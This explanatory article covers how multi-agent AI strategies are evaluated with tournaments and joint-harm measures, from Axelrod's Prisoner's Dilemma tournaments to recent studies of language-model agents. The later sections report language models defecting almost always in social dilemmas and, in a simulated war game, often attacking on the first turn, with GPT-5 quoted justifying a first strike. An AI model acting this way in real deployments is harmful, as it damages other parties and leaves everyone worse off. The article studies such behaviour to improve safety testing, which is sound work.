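# Evaluating multi-agent AI strategies with tournaments and joint-harm measures

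## What it means to evaluate a policy that meets other policies

Multi-agent evaluation tests AI systems, or much simpler decision rules, in settings where each one's result depends on what the others do. Its two main tools are tournaments, which play candidates against one another and compare their scores, and joint-harm measures, which quantify the damage that the players do together, up to mutual destruction. Researchers were running tournaments between small hand-written programs by about 1980.

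These evaluations test a policy, also called a strategy, which is the rule, program or model that decides what an agent does in each situation. An entrant is a policy submitted to a tournament. A turn is a single choice by the players, a match is one complete play of a game by a fixed set of entrants, and a round is one full pass of the tournament, after which the set of entrants may change. Many papers use "round" to mean a turn. The payoff is the number a player receives for an outcome, and it represents everything that player cares about in the game.

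On an ordinary benchmark, a model answers a fixed list of questions, and its score means the same thing whoever else has taken the test. In a multi-agent evaluation, the other players are part of the test, so a policy's score depends on which players it meets. The effect is easiest to see in a very small game.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate, which helps the group but is worse for the player, or to defect, which is better for the player but harms the group. In the familiar story, the players are two robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each leniency for testifying against the other. A robber cooperates by staying silent and defects by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the story to the mathematician Albert Tucker and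 the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

In each pair of payoffs below, the row player's comes first. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) describes these values as the most common in the literature.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
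|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the other player defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defection is better either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

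Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection alone goes from 3 to 5. The definition concerns only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for every player in it.

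The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. The standard notation is T for the temptation to defect alone (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S poses the same dilemma. When the game runs over many turns, researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who cooperate. The condition holds here, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

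A game like this is called mixed-motive because the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 3 each to 1 each) and partly conflict (each would most like to be the only defector). Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that virtually every real-world strategic interaction of interest is mixed-motive.

### Three policies over ten turns

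If the same two players meet for many turns, a policy can respond to what happened on earlier turns. Three example policies are the cooperator, which always cooperates; the defector, which always defects; and tit for tat, which cooperates on the first turn and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in the early 1980s.

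Let them play a round-robin, a tournament in which every entrant meets every other, with ten turns to a match. Each policy also plays one match against a copy of itself. That is self-play, while matches between different policies are cross-play. (Self-play is optional. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper describe their standard tournaments as leaving it out.)

When the cooperator meets the defector, the cooperator scores 0 and the defector scores 5 on each of the ten turns, so the match ends 0 to 50. Tit for tat cooperates with the defector only on the first turn, scoring 0 against 5. Both players defect on the remaining nine turns and score 1 each turn, so the match ends 9 to 14. Two defectors each score 1 a turn and finish on 10. In all the other pairings, both players always cooperate and finish on 30 each.

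| Policy | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against tit for tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 50 | 10 | 14 | 24.67 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23 |
| Cooperator | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

The defector wins, and someone who had to pick a policy from this table alone would probably pick it.

### A score is relative to a population

That would be a mistake in many settings, because the ranking is a fact about this particular field. The population is the set of policies an entrant may meet, with the share of each. An entrant's expected score is the average of its match scores, weighted by those shares. Write c, d and t for the shares of cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players, and the three expected scores are:

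- cooperator: 30c + 30t
- tit for tat: 30c + 30t + 9d
- defector: 50c + 14t + 10d

Subtracting the second line from the third shows that the defector beats tit for tat exactly when 20c + d is greater than 16t. With equal shares, the comparison is 21 against 16, so the defector leads. Nearly all of that lead comes from its match against the cooperator, in which it scores 50 points. In a population with no cooperators, defectors would have to outnumber tit-for-tat players by more than sixteen to one to stay ahead.

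Adding a second copy of tit for tat brings the field to four members and changes the average scores. Tit for tat now averages 24.75, the cooperator 22.5 and the defector 22. The defector falls from first place to last even though its program is unchanged. Tit for tat comes first without outscoring any opponent in a match.

One can measure an agent's performance in social dilemmas such as this one only relative to a population of agents, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *CoopEval*, a benchmark that puts language models into such games. Glynatsi and colleagues ran 45,600 tournaments among policies drawn at random from a pool of 195. They used four formats, some with random errors in the moves and some with matches of uncertain length, and found no single policy that performs well across all these conditions. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015)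 re-analysed Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit for tat's success depended on the design of the tournament, the criterion of success and the payoff values.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side gains whatever the other loses, are the exception. An equilibrium policy in such a game guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. As Hammond and colleagues point out, a designer can therefore build a maximally capable player without taking other players into account.

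One could apply the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma by scoring each policy on its worst possible match, which requires no assumption about the population. Over ten turns, the minimum score is 10 points for the defector, 9 for tit for tat, and 0 for the cooperator. The defector leads again, but only by one point over tit for tat, and it scores just 14 points against a tit-for-tat opponent, where either of the other policies would score 30. Ranking policies by their worst case amounts to assuming that every opponent is an enemy. That is sensible in chess, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it favors a policy that gives up points when the other player might have been willing to cooperate.

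### The top scorer can leave the group worst off

The score table also omits how each entrant affected the players it met. Joint welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs in a match, accounts for this. A turn of mutual cooperation is worth 6 to the pair, a turn with one defector 5, and a turn of mutual defection 2.

Over ten turns, the defector's matches produce joint welfare of 50 with the cooperator, 23 with tit for tat and 20 with its copy. Every match without a defector produces 60. Ranking the policies by average joint welfare over their three matches reverses the order of the table, with the cooperator first at 56.67, tit for tat second at 47.67 and the defector last at 31. The defector has the highest individual average, 24.67, while its opponents average 6.33 against it.

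Things get worse if people act on the ranking. Suppose many users read the original table and all deploy the winner, the defector. Defectors then meet only defectors, and each scores 10, half of what the last-placed cooperator scored in the mixed field. No user can do better by switching back alone, because in a population of defectors tit for tat scores 9 and the cooperator scores 0. The ranking was correct for the field tested, but users changed that field by acting on it.

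The cooperator has the best joint welfare of the three policies, but that does not make it a good policy to deploy, because the defector earns most of its points by exploiting it. Joint welfare alone is as incomplete a guide as the individual score, so an evaluator needs both.

### Why this matters for AI agents

The example doesn't depend on the players being simple. The same questions apply if two companies' purchasing agents, or two states' military advisers, replace the three small programs: which policies will this one meet, and what happens to everyone when it does?

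AI agents have begun to interact with one another. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare but already did tasks ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), who built a set of high-stakes scenarios from classic games called *GT-HarmBench*, say that agents increasingly interact in militaries, financial markets and cybersecurity.

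Testing has changed more slowly. The 2025 report described the systems of the time as "developed and tested in isolation", and a year later Cobben and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks still evaluate one model at a time. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues could identify only two benchmarks on multi-agent systems among the hundreds on the public leaderboards: Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business, and knowledge tests on finance. Even that count seems too high. This shows what a buyer can look up, but it is weak evidence about what safety teams do in private, because leaderboards mostly compare capability.

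Testing each agent carefully on its own is not enough, because agents that all do what their owners want can still cause harm together. The defector may serve its owner faithfully, yet a population of defectors ends up with 10 points each. Hammond and colleagues claim that capable, aligned agents, even with arbitrarily similar objectives, can together produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes.

They also ran a small experiment in which the agents had no conflict of interest. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which had it pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which had it pull over to the left. Each convention works well among drivers who share it. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs when they were put together in simulated traffic, while unspecialised base models failed in 2 of 40. The models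 are old and the researchers chose the clash on purpose, so the failure rate is weak evidence of what would happen on real roads. But the experiment does show that testing either model only with others trained on the same rules could have missed the problem.

The evidence on conflicts of interest is more recent. Tewolde and colleagues gave six language models, most of them from 2025, four one-shot social dilemmas that included the Prisoner's Dilemma. The newer models defected nearly every time, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its choices in most of the games. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and defection is the dominant choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so in one sense the models got the right answer. The finding is awkward because a user who deploys an agent to get the best deal gives it much the same instruction, and the agent would be rated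 as competent in a single-agent test.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, concludes that tests should cover the whole system rather than its separate components. This means assembling all the agents and their infrastructure as they will be deployed, then letting the agents interact repeatedly in a controlled environment. Question-and-answer tests generally cannot replace this, because failures between agents often take time to emerge and spread.

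The advice is sound but hard to follow. A developer can bring its own agents together, but its product will mostly meet other people's agents, and Hammond and colleagues note that commercial sensitivity may keep developers from testing their systems together. Most evaluators therefore have to build a stand-in for the real encounter, starting with the game the agents play.

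## Choosing the game and its rules

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual starting point, but a defection in it is hard to interpret because both greed (T > R) and fear of being the only one to cooperate (P > S) give a player reason to defect. Two related games, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, each remove one of these reasons.

In Chicken, greed is the only remaining reason to defect. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins, but if both go straight they crash, which is far worse for each than losing. The order of the payoffs is T > R > S > P.

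| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

A driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve. That gives two equilibria, each with one winner and one loser, and each driver prefers the one they win. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, swerving has an average payoff of −q and going straight has an average payoff of (1 − q) − 1000q. These are equal when q is 1/1000, so the drivers crash once in a million matches on average. If the payoff for a crash were −10 instead of −1000, q would be 1/10 and they would crash once in a hundred matches.

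Chicken tests whether a policy backs down, which makes it a natural base for tests of mutual destruction. A policy that always goes straight beats every policy that swerves but crashes whenever it plays a copy of itself, which a tournament without self-play would miss.

In the Stag Hunt, only fear remains. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these payoffs:

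| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The Stag Hunt tests whether players trust each other to cooperate. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, because neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting stag. Hunting hare separately is also an equilibrium. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so hunting stag is better only when p is above 3/4. A hunter who doesn't know what the other will do, and treats both options as equally likely, should therefore hunt hare, which game theorists call the risk-dominant choice.

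Running the same policy through all three games helps distinguish distrust from exploitation. A policy that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma looks distrustful if it also hunts hare in Stag Hunt and swerves in Chicken, but exploitative if it hunts stag and refuses to swerve. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) uses these three games and two others to evaluate language-model agents.

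### When one move can end the match

In an ordinary repeated match, a player who suffers a defection can retaliate on the next turn, but a catastrophe may leave no next turn. If the designer models this by ending the match at the first attack, the test cannot distinguish some policies. Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation, for example, become identical, because both wait on every turn until someone else attacks, which ends the match. The results cannot show whether an entrant would have retaliated or forgiven.

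Letting a move end the match also makes the absolute size of the payoffs matter, not just the differences between them. If each turn of mutual restraint is worth 3, and a successful attack is worth 5 and ends the match, a player who expects many more turns should wait. Subtracting 4 from every payoff keeps their ranking the same, but waiting now loses 1 a turn, while attacking gains 1 and stops the losses, so the player should attack at once. The subtraction would make no difference in a match whose length doesn't depend on the players. A designer who lets a move end the match therefore has to state what the players receive afterwards, even if it is nothing.

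### Whether the players know the last turn

Suppose that both players know a Prisoner's Dilemma match will last exactly ten turns. The standard argument starts at the end:

1. On turn 10 there is no later turn on which to reward or punish anyone. The players face a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and both defect.
2. On turn 9 both players know that they will defect on turn 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating can't buy any goodwill, so both defect.
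3. The same holds on turn 8, given what will happen on turns 9 and 10, and so on back to turn 1.

This is backward induction, and it leaves each player with 10 points instead of 30.

A tournament can unravel in the same way. A policy that plays tit for tat for nine turns and then defects scores 32 against tit for tat, two more than tit for tat scores against its own copy. But once this policy is common, one that starts defecting on turn 9 does better, because it scores 30 against the common policy, which scores only 28 against its own copy. Each time the field adapts, the best turn to start defecting moves one turn earlier.

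The argument needs strong assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a slight suspicion that the other player might not always defect can make it rational to cooperate for a while. The players must also keep expecting a defection next turn even after a long run of cooperation, which is a strange belief. In practice, people in long matches of known length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few turns.

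Hiding the exact length of a match doesn't prevent backward induction if the players all know an upper limit. Players who know only that a match will last at most 15 turns can start the induction at turn 15. The usual remedy is to continue the match after every turn with some fixed probability p, so the players never know in advance which turn will be the last.

How large p must be depends on the policy that does the punishing. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates with grim trigger expects

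3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p).

A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 on every later turn, so expects

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, which means p ≥ 1/2. The general condition is p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Tit for tat punishes more mildly, and an opponent can exploit it by alternating defection and cooperation, so it sustains cooperation only when p ≥ 2/3. Even a high p doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any p.

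People cooperate more when they don't know which turn will be the last. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports results from an earlier human experiment that compared random-length and fixed-length matches with the same expected number of turns. People cooperated on 37.6% of choices when the continuation probability p was 0.75, which gives four turns on average, and on 21.4% when they knew there would be exactly four.

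Language models seem to respond more to whether a game has a known end than to the probability that it continues. The six models that Zheng and colleagues tested also cooperated more when future play was possible, but adapted less than people did. Tewolde and colleagues found that changing the continuation probability did not affect how well repetition sustained cooperation, and *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar result. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain, while smaller models played the same either way. None of the models in that study worked backwards from the last turn. The paper suggests that the larger model had learned a general association between open-ended games and cooperation. So p ≥ 1/2 describes when rational players could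 sustain cooperation, but it may poorly predict what a given model does.

Designers can also get the ending rule wrong by accident. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier paper, which had judged models against the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. Every match ran for 15 turns, but the prompts did not include this information. Without it, sustained cooperation (89% to 95% of valid choices, through turn 15) did not depart from rational play, so the authors withdrew the comparison. An evaluator should check what information the prompt includes about the ending, because the length written into the code is irrelevant if the players don't know it.

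### How many play, and whether they can talk

Adding players can raise the rate of catastrophe even if nobody becomes more aggressive. If each player independently holds back with probability 0.9 and one attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, a turn passes peacefully 81% of the time with two players, 73% with three and 35% with ten. Attacks per player are therefore worth counting as well as catastrophes per match.

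Adding players can change the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a shared resource that survives only if more than a certain number of people contribute to protecting it. Contributing is usually a loss for the individual, but defection is no longer dominant, because when exactly that number of others have contributed, one more contribution saves the resource for everyone. By contrast, in a Stag Hunt that needs every hunter, cooperation gets harder as the group grows. With ten hunters and the payoffs above, each must be about 97% sure of every other hunter before hunting the stag is worth the risk.

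Letting players send messages also tests whether policies can coordinate, make threats or deceive. In the simplest version, which game theorists call cheap talk, messages don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. Cheap talk leaves defection dominant in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player can promise to cooperate and then defect. It should help more in the Stag Hunt above, where a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by lying. In Chicken, the most useful message is a threat to go straight, but two players who both carry out that threat crash.

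The designer has to decide when messages arrive and who sees them. Huh and Mohapatra, for instance, put a separate talking stage with a set number of exchanges before each action, and let players choose whom to contact. Binding contracts and mediators are a stronger intervention than messages because they can change what a player gains by defecting.

### Numbers or rankings

A prompt can give the payoffs as numbers or only rank the outcomes from best to worst. In theory the unit of measurement doesn't matter, because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the best replies or the equilibria.

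Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game strategically unchanged, but it can change how language models play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 ten-turn Prisoner's Dilemma matches in which each of five commercial models played against itself, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation rates changed in all five models, often in different directions. Grok 4.20's rate varied most, between 27.4% and 91.0% depending on the factor, and Claude Haiku 4.5's varied least, between 37.1% and 45.2%. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more after an instruction to be selfish than after one to be cooperative. The study doesn't establish why. The size of the stakes may not be the cause, because small payoffs are also written as decimals instead of whole numbers.

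Rankings avoid this problem but leave out information that the evaluator needs. For the same ranking, the continuation threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The evaluator also can't use ranks to calculate joint welfare or distinguish a damaging war from a ruinous one. It is probably better to give numerical payoffs and repeat the test at several scales. If the result changes with the scale, a single cooperation rate isn't very informative.

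### A test of three rule changes

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, varied three of these rules one at a time. In the baseline, two players each chose every turn whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the match. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection and doing nothing as cooperation. The code capped every match at ten turns, but the baseline prompt described the number of turns as unknown.

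One variant added a third player, another announced the ten-turn limit, and the last let players post public messages. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) each played 20 matches under each set of rules, 320 in all. The final column below is derived from Chupilkin's counts of attackers.

| Rules | Matches ending in war | Wars starting on turn 1 | One attacker | Several attackers | Share of players who attacked |
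|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 25 | 27 | 49.4% |
| Three players | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 14 | 51 | 62.1% |
| Known end | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 28 | 52 | 82.5% |
| Public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 27 | 7 | 25.6% |

Telling the players when the game would end had the largest effect, although it changed only what they knew. Three-quarters of the 80 wars began on turn 1, as backward induction would predict, and only one began on turn 10. Backward induction was also the main theme of 27.3% of the models' private explanations, compared with 1.2% in the baseline. In one case, Gemini reasoned from turn 10 back to turn 1 before attacking. The models produced these explanations on request, and Chupilkin warns against assuming that they reveal the models' thinking.

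Adding a third player seems to have made the models more aggressive. War would be somewhat more common with three players even if each were no more likely to attack, but the share of players who attacked also rose. Sonnet, which had no wars in the baseline, had them in 30% of its three-player matches.

The result for messages is harder to explain. Chupilkin credits signalling and trust-building, and some messages fit that account. One GPT-5 player, for example, proposed that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it a turn ahead. But according to the paper, players could read messages only on later turns, so wars on turn 1 fell from 51 to 33 before anyone had read one. If the code worked as described, most of the effect came from knowing that a channel existed, or from having to write a message that the other player would see. Wars with several attackers fell from 27 to 7, while the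 number with one attacker hardly changed.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The baseline war rates work out to 95% for GPT-5, 90% for Gemini, 75% for GPT-5 Mini and zero for Sonnet, so no model is at the 65% average. The direction of the effects is more dependable, since no model went against the pattern and the order of the four conditions stays the same if any one model is removed.

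None of those checks varied the wording, though, and all the prompts belong to one family. Han and colleagues also announced that their matches would last ten turns, yet their models still cooperated often, with Grok cooperating up to 91% of the time. They used different models and a different story, and a defection didn't end the match. Still, Chupilkin's finding that a known end always leads to war may not apply to other games and prompts.

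The ranked payoffs make it unclear what a rational player should have done. The baseline prompt doesn't state whether players receive a separate payoff for each peaceful turn. If they do, backward induction can fail, because attacking on turn 9 also forfeits the payoff from turn 10. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, waiting on turn 9 and fighting on turn 10 earns 3 + 1 = 4, less than the 5 from attacking a player who waits. Raising the payoff for mutual attack from 1 to 2.5 doesn't change the ranking, but the same plan then earns 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, more than attacking on turn 9.

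The ranking also leaves out mutual destruction, because each player does better in a war between two attackers than as the only one to hold back. GPT-5 defended a first strike by saying that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". In Chicken, where mutual attack is the worst outcome for both players, avoiding the worst payoff would be a reason to hold back.

Because a single attack ended a match, the study provides little evidence about retaliation or how peace breaks down over time. Of the 231 wars, 203 began on the first turn, so the study is mostly about opening moves. Each match also used a single model for all its players, so the study did not test how Sonnet would fare against GPT-5.

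## Choosing the opponents and the pairings

Self-play, which Chupilkin used, needs no other entrants and shows what happens if everyone deploys the same policy, but not how that policy does against different ones. For example, the cooperator and tit for tat get the same score against their own copies, although a defector does far better against the cooperator than against tit for tat.

An evaluator who wants to know more has to bring in other players. The main options are these:

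| Design | Who the policy meets | What it reveals | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Its own copies | What happens if everyone deploys it | Exploitation, and clashes with other conventions |
| Round-robin | Every other entrant | Who does well in this field | How far the ranking depends on who entered |
| Fixed panel | The same reference policies for every candidate | Progress between versions | Tuning to the panel |
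| Held-out opponents | Policies its developers have never seen | Whether good results carry over to strangers | Behaviour the organisers didn't think to include |
| Mixed group, as the majority (resident) | Mostly copies, plus a few others | Whether cooperation survives a few outsiders | How the policy copes when outnumbered |
| Mixed group, as the minority (visitor) | Mostly others | Whether it adapts to their conventions | What happens once it becomes common |

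### Axelrod's two tournaments

The best-known round-robins are still Axelrod's. He reported the first in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) and the second in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), and described both again in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

For his first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He received fourteen. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Axelrod ran the round-robin five times to get more stable scores. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and won with an average of 504 points a match. For comparison, two players would get 600 points each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they always defected.

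Axelrod calls an entry nice if it is never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few turns. The top eight entries were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. The nice entries scored about 600 points against one another, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages.

Occasional attempts to exploit an opponent lowered a program's own score. A program called JOSS played like tit for tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. In its match with tit for tat, JOSS's first unprovoked defection, on turn 6, set off a chain of alternating retaliation. Another on turn 25 started a second chain, and from then on both players defected on every turn. The match ended 236 to 241.

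The nice entries all scored about 600 with each other, so their order depended on their scores against the rest, and was largely determined by two "kingmakers" among those other entries. The more important was DOWNING, which estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, then made the choice with the best estimated long-term score. It initially assumed that opponents don't respond at all, so it always defected on the first two turns. Tit for tat and the second-placed entry reacted in a way that led DOWNING to cooperate, but the other nice entries did badly against it. Without DOWNING, which finished tenth, the top rankings might have been quite different.

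Axelrod also found three programs that would have won if someone had entered them. The first was TIT FOR TWO TATS, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. He had sent it to contestants as a sample of the format. The second had won a preliminary tournament, and the third was DOWNING with a more optimistic opening assumption.

He then ran a second tournament with some important changes.

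| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Entries, besides RANDOM | 14 | 62, from six countries |
| Entrants | Academics, mostly published on game theory | Mostly computer hobbyists, with some academics |
| What they knew | For most, the results of a preliminary tournament | A detailed analysis of the first tournament |
| Match length | Exactly 200 turns | Five different lengths, unknown to the players |
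| Winner | Tit for tat | Tit for tat |

With the new match lengths, entrants no longer knew which turn would be last. Under the announced rules, each match had a 0.346% chance of ending after each turn, but Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His paper lists only four (63, 77, 151 and 308 turns). Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, infer the fifth, 156, from the average of 151 that he reported. Matches would have averaged 289 turns under the announced rules, so they were about half as long as entrants had reason to expect.

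Tit for tat won again, although every entrant knew it was the program to beat. The policies that would have won the first tournament did much worse in the second. TIT FOR TWO TATS, entered by the biologist John Maynard Smith, came 24th, and two revised versions of DOWNING finished in the bottom half.

Part of the reason was an entry called TESTER. It defects on the first turn, cooperates on the next two and then defects every other turn, unless its opponent retaliates. TESTER never defects twice in a row, so TIT FOR TWO TATS keeps cooperating and gets about 1.5 points a turn to TESTER's 4. TIT FOR TAT retaliates at once, so TESTER starts cooperating and both players soon earn 3 a turn.

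Exploiting the forgiving entries didn't work well overall either. TESTER finished 46th because its gains from those entries didn't make up for the cooperation it lost with others. So the best policy for the first field was mediocre in the second, partly because the second field's entrants had read about the first.

### How much tit for tat owed to the field

Axelrod knew that his result might depend on the entrants. He constructed six hypothetical tournaments, each giving extra weight to different kinds of entry, and tit for tat won five of them and came second in the other. But he built all six from the same set of entries, so they can't show how tit for tat would do against policies nobody had submitted.

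Knight and colleagues have since tested this much more thoroughly. The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives. The researchers ran that code inside a modern tournament program instead of rewriting the entries from their descriptions, and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times.

Tit for tat had the highest average score, 2.878 a turn, and won about 63% of the repetitions. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31% of them. It plays much like tit for tat but has ways to end long runs of retaliation, and every 25 turns it checks whether the opponent seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting. Some entries make random choices, and Axelrod's five matches per pair weren't enough to average out the luck, so Borufsen's program might well have won the original tournament with different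 random numbers.

Danny Champion's second-placed program, which fell to 12th in the reproduction, is another reason to be cautious about close rankings. The researchers found and fixed a bug in its code, which failed to reset a counter between matches, but they don't know whether the bug affected the 1980 result. Only 0.087 points a turn separated first place from twelfth, so a small error could move an entry many places.

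Players in the second tournament cooperated on 75% of turns on average. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants knew about tit for tat's first win and designed programs to resemble it or get along with it. Its second win is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because the first win had influenced which programs it played against.

The researchers tested how easily a few more entrants could have changed the winner. They took 209 strategies from a modern library and added every possible set of one to four to the original field, making almost 79 million line-ups. With one newcomer, tit for tat won 177 of the 209 line-ups. It won 72% of the line-ups with two newcomers, 61% with three and 75% with four. Most of its defeats were to Borufsen's program. Newcomers won fewer than 2% of the line-ups, even when there were four of them.

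The paper is wrong to treat the first of these results as a rise in tit for tat's chances from 63% to 85%, because the two figures measure different things. The 63% is a share of the runs of one line-up, which differ by luck, while the 85% is a share of line-ups, each scored over many repeated matches. Still, the newcomers' record suggests that tit for tat is hard to dislodge while the original entries make up nearly all of the field.

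Tit for tat loses first place much more easily in other conditions. When Knight and colleagues put all 272 strategies into one tournament, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the originals at 16th, so tit for tat finished lower still. When the original field played with a 1% chance of each move being reversed, Borufsen's program came 10th and again finished ahead of tit for tat. An accidental defection can start the same kind of cycle of retaliation that ruined the match with JOSS. The researchers concede that the noisy test is a little unfair, because the original programmers would probably have handled errors differently if the rules had included them.

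Glynatsi and colleagues also found that policies that excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against a wider variety of opponents. Axelrod's result reproduces well, but the objection to tit for tat's reputation seems right, because a win in a cooperative, error-free field is not evidence that a policy is good in general.

### Outscoring every opponent and still losing

Round-robins also reward something other than winning matches, as zero-determinant strategies clearly show. These strategies have attracted interest since work by William Press and Freeman Dyson. A zero-determinant strategy cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the previous turn. If those probabilities are set carefully, the strategy can force a fixed relationship between its own long-run score and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

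Here is an extortionate example for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The policy cooperates with probability:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the opponent defected
- 7/26 after it defected and the opponent cooperated
- 0 after both defected.

Let a, b, c and d be the shares of turns that end in each of these outcomes, in the same order, over a very long match. The policy cooperates on a share a + b of all turns. The probabilities above give the same share as (11/13)a + (1/2)b + (7/26)c. Setting the two equal and multiplying by 26 gives

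4a + 13b = 7c.

The policy's average score is X = 3a + 5c + d, and its opponent's is Y = 3a + 5b + d. Since the four shares add up to 1, the equation above is the same as

X − 1 = 3(Y − 1).

The policy therefore earns three times as much above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 as its opponent does. The two scores can't both be below 1, so in the long run the policy never finishes behind. An opponent can average more than 1 point a turn only under this unequal split.

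Now put this extortioner into a round-robin with the three simple policies, including self-play. These are the scores per turn in very long matches:

| Policy | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against tit for tat | Against extortioner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| Extortioner | 3.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 |

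The extortioner never loses a match, but it comes last in the tournament because it does well only against the cooperator, which doesn't retaliate. Its matches against tit for tat or a copy of itself eventually settle into permanent mutual defection.

A generous zero-determinant policy reverses the relationship. It takes the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, so it can't outscore its opponent in the long run. Knight and colleagues added the strategies from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin to Axelrod's second field. ZD-GTFT-2, a generous policy whose shortfall is twice its opponent's, came first with 2.834 points a turn. Tit for tat came fourth, and the other zero-determinant entries were scattered through the ranking. That field was also very cooperative, with players cooperating on about 73% of turns, so the generous policy's win, like tit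 for tat's, doesn't show that it would win in other fields.

### Fixed panels and hidden opponents

A large round-robin requires many matches, and its scores are hard to compare over time because each new entrant changes everyone else's average. Playing every candidate against the same small panel of opponents solves both problems.

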